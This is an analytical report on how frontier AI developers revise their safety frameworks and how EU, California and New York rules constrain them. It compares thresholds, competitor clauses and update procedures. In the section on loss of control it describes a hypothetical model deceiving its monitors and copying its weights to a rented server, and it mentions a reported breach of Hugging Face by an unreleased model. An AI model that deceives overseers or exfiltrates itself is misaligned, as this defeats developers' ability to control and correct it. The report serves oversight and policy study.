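Anthropic limits changes to some safeguards more than to others. It must not make its ASL-3 protections less robust, but it may depart from other practices described in a Risk Report if it reports noteworthy changes, generally in a later Risk Report. It should also make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. For example, it could turn off part of its internal monitoring for two weeks to fix a fault, and it would not have to amend the policy to do so. Because Risk Reports come three to six months apart, the public might learn of this months after the monitoring resumed.

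OpenAI has more freedom to change its safeguards. Its Preparedness Framework lists examples of safeguards but warns readers not to treat them as a definitive checklist. It does require the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group assesses whether they do and the chief executive or a delegate decides, so the company could remove a particular filter and still comply if they judged the rest to be enough.

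A company can also change what its framework requires by reinterpreting the text. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about what the policy means, and OpenAI's advisory group decides unclear cases about which models the framework covers. Outsiders can compare two versions of a text, but they can rarely see that a company has begun to read the same sentence more leniently. A strict update clause may even encourage this, because it makes openly amending the text harder than reinterpreting it in a convenient way. To make such changes visible, companies would need to log important interpretations as well as amendments.

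A company can also tighten its practices before it updates its framework, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when it expanded its monitoring and paused some training. In April 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it was still using the 2025 thresholds when it rated Astra Critical. This broke no rule, because OpenAI had not committed to making the update.

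### Clauses that depend on competitors

Competitor clauses tie a company's safeguards or pauses to what other developers do. Under certain conditions, Anthropic adds to the basic level of protection it promises, while OpenAI may lower the high level it promises.

| Clause | When it applies | What the company does | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delays until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead | No duty to delay |
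| Anthropic, competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models, now or soon, can make strong safety arguments | Meets or exceeds their overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary | No duty to delay |
| Anthropic, general upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Makes a significant effort to match or exceed it, without necessarily delaying | No duty to match it |
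| OpenAI, marginal risk | Rigorous confirmation that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | May reduce the safeguards it requires in that area | Safeguards stay as they are |

The most important difference is in the last column. Companies know little about each other's unreleased models and internal safeguards, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to determine whether one of its scenarios applies, in which case it would use its best judgement. When the situation is uncertain, Anthropic therefore keeps only its basic commitments, while OpenAI keeps its full ones.

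Anthropic's scenarios also leave out the case it uses to justify making its commitments conditional, where a close rival with weak safeguards presses ahead. One such rival would release Anthropic from the second commitment, which applies only if all the relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments. Anthropic could still choose to hold back. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up.

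OpenAI may lower its requirements only if it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledges the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. It must also share information to support its claim that they are more protective. Staying more protective requires little when the other developer has almost no safeguards, so most of the protection comes from the first condition.

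Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions in a less visible way. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, it considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI does not attach the three conditions to that step. A company that wanted to avoid announcing weaker safeguards could instead conclude that its planned safeguards were sufficient because so many dangerous models were already available.

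Google DeepMind's misuse assessments allow a similar comparison, as did the "uniquely enable" condition in Meta's first framework. Under that condition, a rival's release could have kept Meta's model below the threshold, so Meta would have had no adjustment to announce.

### Whether competitor clauses prevent a race or start one

Anthropic justifies conditional commitments by pointing to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful company stops on its own, careless companies will set the pace of development. The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, so the world may end up less safe than if it had continued.

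GovAI largely accepts this. In its view, Anthropic had three options when its promise to pause began to look unrealistic. It could keep the promise and fall behind, keep the promise and use an escape clause when the time came, or drop the promise and explain why. GovAI prefers the third, because an escape clause gives a company a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk is small even when it is not. Anthropic's previous policy had such a clause, and OpenAI's clause works on the same principle.

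But GovAI also worries that other companies will treat Anthropic's change as permission to weaken their own commitments, without adding anything like its Risk Reports. An actual pause, in which a company gives up revenue because its model is too dangerous, would also have sent the public a stronger signal than a published report can. That signal might have helped bring about the common rules that Anthropic wants.

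A deeper problem with the argument from marginal risk is that every developer can make it truthfully, even though together they are responsible for the whole risk. Suppose ten developers have models that can help someone make a weapon, and none has good filters. Each can correctly say that improving its own filters would change little, since an attacker would use one of the other nine models. Anthropic partly guards against this by promising to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, however small its marginal contribution.

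Clauses like OpenAI's can also trigger one another. Suppose three developers block 99, 95 and 60 percent of dangerous requests, and the first two both have OpenAI's clause. The second cites the third and lowers its own rate to 80 percent. The first now has a rival without comparable safeguards, so it lowers its rate to 85 percent. Each is still more protective than the rival it cited, but the first developer now lets through 15 dangerous requests in 100 instead of one. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should stop this at the first step, but it may not, because each company would measure its own small addition to the risk against a baseline that the previous company had just made worse.

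Anthropic's clause on better safeguards is meant to have the opposite effect, and GovAI urges other companies to copy it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a similar mechanism in hiring. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks recruits who chose the company because of a responsible practice to tell the employers they turned down, and he reports that those employers soon become much more interested in the practice. This is an executive's account of his own company's influence, and the mechanism probably works best for practices that cost little. A rival might copy a reporting channel to attract engineers, but is less likely to give up six months of sales. Anthropic's clause has the same limit, since it covers only safeguards that Anthropic could adopt at a cost no greater than its competitor's, and it does not require Anthropic to delay anything.

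Both sides of the argument support common rules. GovAI argues that if collective action is the core problem, Anthropic should press harder for regulation, and by November Amodei was proposing legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and limit the pace of development. Until such rules exist, OpenAI's approach seems the better of the two, provided the company uses its clause openly. It starts from a high level of protection and requires the company to provide proof before any reduction and to announce the reduction. When Anthropic decides that none of its scenarios applies, it has nothing to announce, and readers must wait for a Risk Report to learn how much weight it gave to its rivals.

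### Raising a threshold a week before a release

Suppose a company plans to release a model on 8 June. On 1 June, tests suggest that the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background make a known biological weapon. Managers believe the framework's threshold is too low and want to raise it so that it covers only models that can take a novice through the entire process, which this model cannot do.

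Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would propose the new wording. The board would have to consult the trust and approve the change within the week. Anthropic could then publish the new version on 8 June, with a changelog entry describing the change, and release the model the same day. It would not have to give reasons, invite comments or wait. A worried employee could file an anonymous report, but a properly approved change would not breach the policy.

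Even with the higher threshold, Anthropic would still have other duties. If the model was significantly more capable than those whose risks the company had already analysed publicly, Anthropic would have to publish a risk analysis when it released the model. If its latest Risk Report described filters on dangerous biology questions, it would have to keep them or report the change.

Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the Head of Preparedness or another listed officer could propose the change, and the legal department would oversee it. Raising a threshold is surely a material change, so the two board bodies would have to see it, though OpenAI does not specify that they must do so before it takes effect. If the new threshold applied from 7 June, OpenAI would have until 7 July, 29 days after the release, to publish the change and its justification. An attentive reader might notice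 the new wording sooner in the safety information OpenAI publishes at launch.

OpenAI would have to change its Preparedness Framework as well, because the same threshold is the framework's High level, which would still require safeguards before release. The chief executive or a delegate would have to decide on that change, normally after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. The clause sets no deadline for publishing the change.

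So both companies could raise the threshold and release the model on schedule. Their managers might be right to raise it, since a threshold can be badly worded. Anthropic has revised its automated research threshold more than once in 2026 and admits that it has "proven difficult to operationalize". But a company should not decide whether a threshold is badly worded when it already has the test results and a release date.

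It would help to apply stricter thresholds at once, but looser ones only to models whose testing begins after the company publishes the change. The June model would then have to meet the old threshold, and the next model could use the new one. If the old threshold was plainly mistaken, the company could still ask its board for a one-time exception and publish its reasons before the release.

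## What successive versions show

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its framework since September 2023, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each revised theirs at least once. Anthropic and OpenAI now explain more fully how they judge a model. But both have dropped rules that tied a particular test result to a particular response, and their changelogs omit some of the most important changes.

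### Anthropic from 2023 to 2026

| Version | In force from | Added or tightened | Loosened or removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First policy | |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Threshold for AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards | Self-replication as a trigger; tests fixed in advance; three-month testing interval |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes; a second AI research threshold | Promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
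| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | | Security against sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Risk Reports; Frontier Safety Roadmap; sabotage as a category | Commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards; higher safety levels; lower AI research threshold |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Statement that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances | AI research threshold reworded |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside review | |
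| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Threshold for novel weapons reworded; rules on reports between Risk Reports refined | |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Duty to disclose that a redaction exists | Fewer staff guaranteed the full Risk Report; AI research threshold narrowed |

Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate itself and adapt on its own. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this requirement into a checkpoint, so reaching that level of ability would only prompt more tests and faster preparation. The company said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat, but no longer thought this level of ability called for ASL-3 protections. Version 3.4 has neither the requirement nor the checkpoint, so self-replication, METR's early example of loss of control, no longer has its own threshold.

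In the same revision, Anthropic relaxed its testing rules, shortly after failing to meet some of them. It reported that its latest evaluations had finished three days after the three-month limit, and that some had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin for further scaling that the policy required. The new version extended the limit to six months and dropped the fixed margin.

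Anthropic had fair reasons for loosening its rules, though doing so just after breaking them invites suspicion. It used the three extra days to improve the tests, and it had no method that could predict the margin with confidence. It also disclosed the lapses itself. But the change removed some of the exact figures that would have helped outsiders recognise the next lapse.

In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for ASL-4 before developing a model that needed ASL-3 protections. It argued that dangerous abilities do not emerge in distinct levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This is more flexible, but the company no longer has to decide what the next danger looks like before it has a model that might come close to it.

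Two months later, Anthropic changed one footnote. Its ASL-3 security standard had excluded from its scope only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic reasoned that its weapons scenario required many people to have an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to make this happen. It also thought that so few employees could steal a model that they did not affect the risk much.

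This argument has a gap, because one employee who stole the weights and posted them online would give everyone an unguarded model. Version 3.4 addresses insiders again, but less strongly. Anthropic recommends that developers past the automated research threshold guard against malicious employees with the highest level of access, and it plans to search its own development logs for worrying behaviour by staff.

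### The moving threshold for AI research

From March 2025, Anthropic had two thresholds for AI research. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate progress. If a model passed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main misalignment risks and explained how it had dealt with them.

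On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold. GovAI points out that the remaining threshold was a version of the old upper one, and that Anthropic no longer promised an affirmative case.

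Anthropic clarified in April that the new wording did not mean doubling researchers' productivity, which would be easier to reach, and in July that it did not cover AI merely offsetting a slowdown. All three changes in 2026 therefore either raised the threshold or resolved an ambiguity in favour of the higher reading.

Each clarification makes sense on its own, because Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. But the policy now has no earlier warning point for AI research. Anthropic notes in version 3.4 that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements, but it has not yet done so. Even with the narrower wording, Anthropic soon determined, in November, that it had met the threshold.

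### The dispute over version 3.0

In version 2.2, Anthropic called its policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that language, along with the escalating safety levels, which had described protections for two levels beyond existing capabilities. It also changed RAND Security Level 4, which is security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights, from a future obligation for Anthropic to a recommendation for the industry.

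Anthropic's main reason was the collective action problem, though the company had also found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid. GovAI reports a further reason, which is that Anthropic had a motive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could bring very costly safeguards or even a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also argues that the very highest security levels are not currently possible.

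The collective action problem explains less of the change than Anthropic suggests, because the old policy already had an exception for it. According to GovAI, the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version had a much broader exception, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic could have kept its commitment and used this exception when needed. In version 3.4, the company concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

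The argument about incentives is more convincing. When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6, it had to make a subjective judgement, and one of the two answers would have created extra work and obligations. Its new policy attaches fewer automatic consequences to the research threshold, and under that policy Anthropic said the threshold had been met. This is consistent with the argument, though one case proves little.

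Version 3.0 did not entirely remove the temptation, because Anthropic can still argue, with the approval of its board and the trust, that its models add little to the risk that rivals already pose.

GovAI's first reaction to version 3.0 was "rather negative", but it became more favourable on closer study. GovAI had already thought a pause unlikely, and it prefers an honest account of a company's limits to a promise the company will not keep. It also stresses that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection. The text supports this, although Anthropic had narrowed its ASL-3 security standard nine months earlier.

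Even so, GovAI thinks Anthropic could have promised more without much added burden. It suggests minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level. GovAI is also unsure whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even the remaining commitments.

Some of the critics whose views GovAI summarises say that Anthropic let a conditional promise look binding, and others say that the promise was firmer than the company now suggests. The old texts support both complaints. Karnofsky describes the abandoned commitments as "implied", but the wording in version 2.2 was explicit. Anthropic also wrote in its changelog for October 2024 that it was maintaining its "commitment not to train or deploy" models without adequate safeguards. The same changelog describes eleven notable changes but does not mention the much wider exception, which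 Anthropic had put in a footnote.

The dates are consistent with a more serious charge, that Anthropic withdrew its commitment just as it began to bind. Anthropic rewrote the policy two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule out the lower research threshold, and it met the remaining threshold within nine months. At that point, it still recommends security at roughly RAND Security Level 4 but no longer promises it.

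However, Anthropic still does much of what the lower threshold would have required. Its August 2026 Risk Report sets out the company's case on misalignment in eight numbered claims, describes its internal monitoring in detail, and includes a section on the argument's limitations. This is close to the old affirmative case. The main difference is that Anthropic no longer has to show that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and can instead explain why it believes the benefits justify the risk.

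The charge is therefore fair about Anthropic's commitments for future models, but the company did not remove protections already in use. The documents do not show whether Anthropic changed the policy because the old commitments were about to become burdensome, though Anthropic acknowledges in its argument about incentives that the burden mattered.

### Anthropic's changes since February 2026

GovAI had objected that Anthropic required independent review of Risk Reports only under narrow conditions. In April, Anthropic gave the trust powers over outside review, which partly addresses the objection.

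In July, Anthropic narrowed internal access to its unredacted Risk Reports. Version 3.3 required the company to share them with all staff who held regular clearance, while version 3.4 requires it to share them with at least 200 employees. Other staff with regular clearance receive a minimally redacted version. Anthropic cites its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. The change still matters because the company relies on employees to notice when the public version leaves out something important.

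The goals in the roadmap vary in difficulty. Anthropic had launched its "moonshot" security projects by 2 April, less than six weeks after version 3.0 took effect, and then replaced that goal with more detailed ones. Finding jailbreaks automatically was harder. In February, Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it could do this by January 2027, but it finished almost three months early. Setting goals can evidently lead a company to do real work, although Anthropic chooses the goals and grades the results.

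Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026 without introducing a new version. The company also posts other news there, such as its revised procedure for reporting breaches, posted in March.

### OpenAI's thresholds in 2023 and 2025

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories, both before and after safeguards. It could deploy only models rated medium or below after safeguards, and develop further only those rated high or below. In April 2025, OpenAI kept only the high and critical levels and rewrote many of the definitions.

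| Threshold | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical, High | An expert can develop a new threat, or people with basic training can create one | People with a basic technical background can create known threats | Looser |
| Biological and chemical, Critical | Among other conditions, anyone at all can create a known threat | That condition removed | Looser |
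| Cyber, Critical | Among other conditions, working zero-day exploits across all software projects | The same for many hardened, critical systems | Stricter |
| Automated AI research, Critical | Fully autonomous research, such as finding and confirming a way to double computing efficiency | A research agent better than any human, or progress five times as fast for several months | Looser |
| Self-replication and escape | Critical if a model can survive and replicate in the wild, or copy itself out despite existing security | No threshold | Removed |
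| Persuasion | Thresholds at every level | No threshold | Removed |

OpenAI explains the removed categories, but its list of key changes omits the changes to individual biological and cyber thresholds. One of these threshold changes could determine whether OpenAI has to stop developing a model. Under the 2023 text, the ability to guide someone with no scientific training through making a known nerve agent was rated Critical, so OpenAI would have had to stop developing a model with that ability unless safeguards lowered its rating. Under the 2025 text, the same ability is rated High, and development can continue with suitable security.

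OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks became easier to reach between 2023 and 2025. Nobody could realistically show that a model can break into "all software projects", so the 2023 condition might never have applied. The 2025 wording is much closer to what OpenAI found in Astra, which it describes as able to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems. Astra might still have qualified under the 2023 text through the other condition, on new kinds of attack, which OpenAI barely changed.

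OpenAI also dropped the rule that a model must rate medium or below after safeguards. It had checked this by repeating its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, an approach it now calls "flawed". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* agrees, because safeguards that work when a tester asks a dangerous question directly can still fail against a jailbreak. The new method, which examines how well each safeguard works, is better, but the new limit is weaker because OpenAI decides for itself when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

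This revision removed the thresholds for two abilities that bear directly on loss of control, self-replication and deception, so some test results that would have required OpenAI to act no longer do. Deception, which OpenAI had tested in 2023 as part of persuasion, now falls under the Research Category for undermining safeguards. The same revision also broadened OpenAI's account of the danger and was the first to give serious attention to misaligned models inside the company.

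Critics disagree about another part of the revision, the removal of "unknown unknowns", or risks that nobody had yet identified. OpenAI had promised in 2023 to search for them continually. thezvi objects to the removal because the category was meant to cover threats before anyone could name them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes it, arguing that the category never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it.

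thezvi also regrets the loss of the low and medium levels, which helped people compare the capabilities of different models. OpenAI replies in its changelog that it did not use those levels in its work. But they had some value for outsiders, who could have seen a model's rating rise from low to medium and known that it was getting closer to a threshold.

### The rewrite OpenAI announced in August 2026

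On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring together its newer safeguards across training and deployment. The announcement came after one of OpenAI's unreleased models breached the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence emerged that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI intends to involve outside organisations. It gave no date for the revision, and no new version is known to have appeared by early December.

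OpenAI has continued to publish its safeguards separately. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company contains models during research, monitors models used internally, and protects against misuse and misalignment after release. A new framework would have to address many of the same topics.

The basic design of OpenAI's framework and much of its wording on Critical cyberattacks date back to 2023, but OpenAI replaced the risk categories, the lower levels and the deployment rule in 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) is only partly right in reporting that most of the framework dates back to 2023.

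The most urgent gap is the standard for Critical models. In 2025, OpenAI gave examples of safeguards only for High models and left those for Critical models to be specified later. It described safeguards for Astra in a separate announcement in September. Until OpenAI adds safeguard requirements for Critical models to the framework, readers have no general standard for judging its next Critical model.

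### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

| Company | Versions | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | May 2024; February 2025; September 2025; April 2026 | Added levels for deceptive reasoning in February 2025 and extended them in September; merged misalignment with automated AI research in April 2026 and introduced tracked levels |
| Meta | 2025; April 2026 | Added loss of control, with a rule that can stop development |
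| xAI | August 2025; December 2025; June 2026 | Removed its numerical limits on dishonesty and on answers to restricted queries in June 2026 |

Meta tightened its rules on loss of control the most, and xAI dropped the most commitments that outsiders could check. Google DeepMind's changes are harder to classify because its framework now treats misalignment as more than exploratory, but places it under a level with lighter requirements.

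These revisions are also a partial test of GovAI's fear that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In the months after Anthropic dropped its commitment, Meta adopted a rule for stopping development and xAI removed its limits, but neither change is clearly a response to Anthropic. OpenAI's next version will be a better test because the company has followed Anthropic before. In 2025 it acknowledged that its reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's, and that it had based its criteria for choosing risks partly on Meta's framework.

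### Promises on paper and in practice

A stricter version of a framework may describe practices that the company never carried out. In 2023, OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company ignored that commitment, along with a promise to test versions of its models trained for particular kinds of misuse. The 2025 text provides for outside evaluation only when OpenAI decides that a release warrants it, which the commentary calls "weaker but more honest". Someone who compared only the two documents would conclude that OpenAI had stopped audits that, by this account, never took place.

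A company can also act more cautiously after loosening its framework. Nine months after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, Eadicicco reported that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models. Version 3.4 of the policy permitted that decision, but a reader could not have predicted it from the text.

The size of a revision is also a poor guide to how much it matters. Version 3.0 drew wide attention because Anthropic called it a comprehensive rewrite and explained it at length. But the wider exception of 2024, contained in a single footnote, had already made the commitment to pause conditional on what rivals did.

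Honest wording can also make a company harder to hold to account. OpenAI had promised audits in writing, so critics could point out that the audits were missing. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI can skip an outside evaluation without breaking any promise.

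## What governments expect of the frameworks

A company that breaks a purely voluntary framework risks little more than bad publicity. The largest AI developers can now face fines under rules in the European Union, California and New York if they fail to manage severe risks. These rules still let each company decide most of what its framework contains, including where to set each threshold.

### The rules in the EU, California and New York

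The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to do this. Signing the Code is voluntary and does not prove compliance with the Act, which applies to these developers whether or not they sign. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the full Code. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta had refused to sign.

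California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Only developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, must publish a framework. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that five to eight companies fall under the law, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

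New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) repeats most of the wording of California's law but is stricter in several places.

| | EU Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
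|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and any others the company identifies | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of a listed kind | Same as California |
| Who sees the framework | AI Office gets the full text; the public gets a summary where necessary | Public, with limited redactions | Public, with limited redactions |
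| Review | Every 12 months, or sooner if there are reasonable grounds | At least yearly | At least yearly |
| Changes | Reasons, version number and date for every update; AI Office gets the new text within five business days | New text and a justification within 30 days of a material change | Same as California |
| Internal use | Company must find the risk acceptable before using a model | Summary of risk assessments to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | The same, but the state must agree to any other schedule |
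| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 3 percent of yearly sales, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

For a company with $10 billion in yearly sales, the EU's maximum is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

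California and New York require frameworks to cover the same ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and internal use. A company must describe how it "approaches" each topic in California, while in New York it must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A company that wrote only that it sets thresholds after consulting experts might satisfy California's wording but would struggle to satisfy New York's. The New York office that administers the law can also issue further rules, but California's law gives the state's Office of Emergency Services no comparable general power.

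### The risks that count

For each of its four named risks, the Code requires a company to define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The company must also look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and may use different criteria for those. Its tests must include open-ended ones that look for unexpected behaviour. Few of the voluntary frameworks combine a fixed list of risks with a search for new ones, as the Code does.

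California's list is narrower. An incident counts toward catastrophic risk only if a model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

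The second item leaves out an important case, attacks in which people supervise the model throughout. If a criminal group used a model to find flaws in a payment network, but its members chose every target and approved every step, the attack could cost billions of dollars and still fall outside California's definition. The EU's definition of cyber offence would cover it, since the model made a large attack easier. Most companies' cyber thresholds also cover help for human attackers, so their frameworks are broader than California's law on this point.

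California's law does not cover harmful manipulation. Neither California nor the EU treats automated AI research as a separate risk, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for it. The EU's Code does list it among the capabilities that can lead to systemic risk, and counts AI systems that create or improve other AI systems as a possible cause of loss of control.

California is stricter than several companies about comparisons with rivals. Its definition excludes harm from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the information is available from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot use the exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same dangerous answer. Meta's first framework and OpenAI's marginal-risk clause leave more room for such arguments. The EU allows one comparison. It exempts a model from the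 Code's security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model.

### Two meanings of loss of control

The EU defines loss of control as the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists possible causes, such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals, but sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. In California and New York, evading control counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could contribute to harm above the legal minimum in a single incident.

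A model that its developer could not shut down for a week, and that caused $10 million in damage, would fit the EU's description. It would not reach the American minimum unless it could plausibly have done far more harm. The requirement of a single incident is also poorly suited to the slow sabotage that concerns Anthropic, which could cause harm through a series of separate events.

OpenAI's compliance framework combines the two approaches by adding evasion of control and California's list of autonomous crimes to the EU's definition. California treats those crimes as separate from evading control. This makes sense because a model could commit extortion while remaining easy to switch off. The combined category helps OpenAI satisfy both sets of rules, but it puts two problems that need different safeguards under one heading.

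Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* argues that policymakers have no shared understanding of loss of control that they can act on, even though the term appears in SB 53, the EU Code and a US Senate bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, has proposed its own taxonomy to provide that understanding.

The differences matter most when a company has to decide whether to report an incident. Suppose a model in ordinary internal use deceives its monitors and copies its weights to a rented server. Staff find the copy the next day and delete it, and nobody is hurt.

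Under the Code, a serious cybersecurity breach includes a model copying its own weights, so the company would have to send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning of the model's role. In California, theft of weights and loss of control are reportable only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Otherwise, the company would have to report the escape only if the model used deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk, and it would have 15 days to do so. New York uses the same definitions but sets a 72-hour deadline.

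California's deception rule also excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it. That exception is sensible, because developers should be free to provoke deception in a laboratory without filing a report each time. But a company might describe almost any safety test as designed to elicit deception, and the law does not specify what happens if a model goes far beyond what the testers had in mind.

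### Risks inside the company

Both American laws require a framework to cover a company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A company must also review its risk assessments before it uses a model extensively in-house. These duties fill a gap in several voluntary frameworks, which concentrate on public release.

OpenAI's compliance framework covers internal use only "in some cases", which may fall short of these duties. The company could argue that the law requires it only to describe its approach, and that it has done so, but the phrase "in some cases" would be harder to defend in New York.

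The public will learn little from the regular summaries in either state. California keeps them confidential and exempts them from its public records law. This is reasonable because a detailed account of how a model might evade its monitors could help an attacker or a rival. But it means outsiders must rely on state officials to notice if a company's private assessment contradicts its public framework.

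### Reviewing and changing a framework

The Code's rules on updates are stronger than most companies' own. A company must assess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe the framework is no longer adequate or the company is no longer following it. Google DeepMind adopted almost the same test in version 3.0, two months after the Code appeared. Under the Code, a near miss can also require an assessment, even if it involved a similar model from another developer.

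In the assessment, the company examines whether the framework suits its current models and those it expects over the next 12 months. It then lists every departure from the framework since the last assessment, with the reasons, and plans how to prevent more. Anthropic disclosed such departures voluntarily in 2024, but the Code makes identifying them part of a regular review.

California requires companies to review their frameworks at least once a year but does not specify what the review must examine. Its main contribution is to require companies to justify material changes, though they can give their reasons after a model's release and could try to avoid the duty by calling a change immaterial.

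The Code comes closer to preventing a change just before a release. It requires a company to have approved its framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market. But this rule appears among the requirements for creating a framework and not among those for updating one, so it is unclear whether it covers later revisions. If it covered all of them, a company could not loosen a threshold one week and use the new version to release a model the next. The AI Office could settle the question by announcing that the two weeks apply to any change that lowers protection.

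### Where company texts fall short

The table below compares official requirements with what companies have published. A gap in a public text does not prove that the company has breached a requirement. For example, OpenAI's document is a public summary of the framework it uses for the EU, and the AI Office may have a fuller version.

| Official requirement | Company text | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| EU: measurable tiers for harmful manipulation | OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and sets no tiers | No published result would show that a model had become more dangerous |
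| EU: continue development, release or use only if the risk is acceptable | OpenAI explicitly rules out only deployment | No clear rule for stopping development |
| EU: estimate when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far | OpenAI publishes no estimate | Readers cannot tell how soon stronger safeguards may be necessary |
| EU: use independent outside evaluators, or justify doing without them | OpenAI "may" seek outside input | Outside evaluation looks optional |
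| EU: give reasons for every update | Anthropic's voluntary policy requires a record of differences, without reasons | A legal gap only if Anthropic's compliance framework has the same omission |
| California and New York: describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds | xAI's June 2026 text mentions risk tiers and acceptance criteria but publishes neither | May be too vague for New York's "in detail" standard |
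| California and New York: manage risks from internal use | Amazon, in the text METR collected in December 2025, promises to wait for safeguards only before public deployment | No equivalent commitment for internal use |

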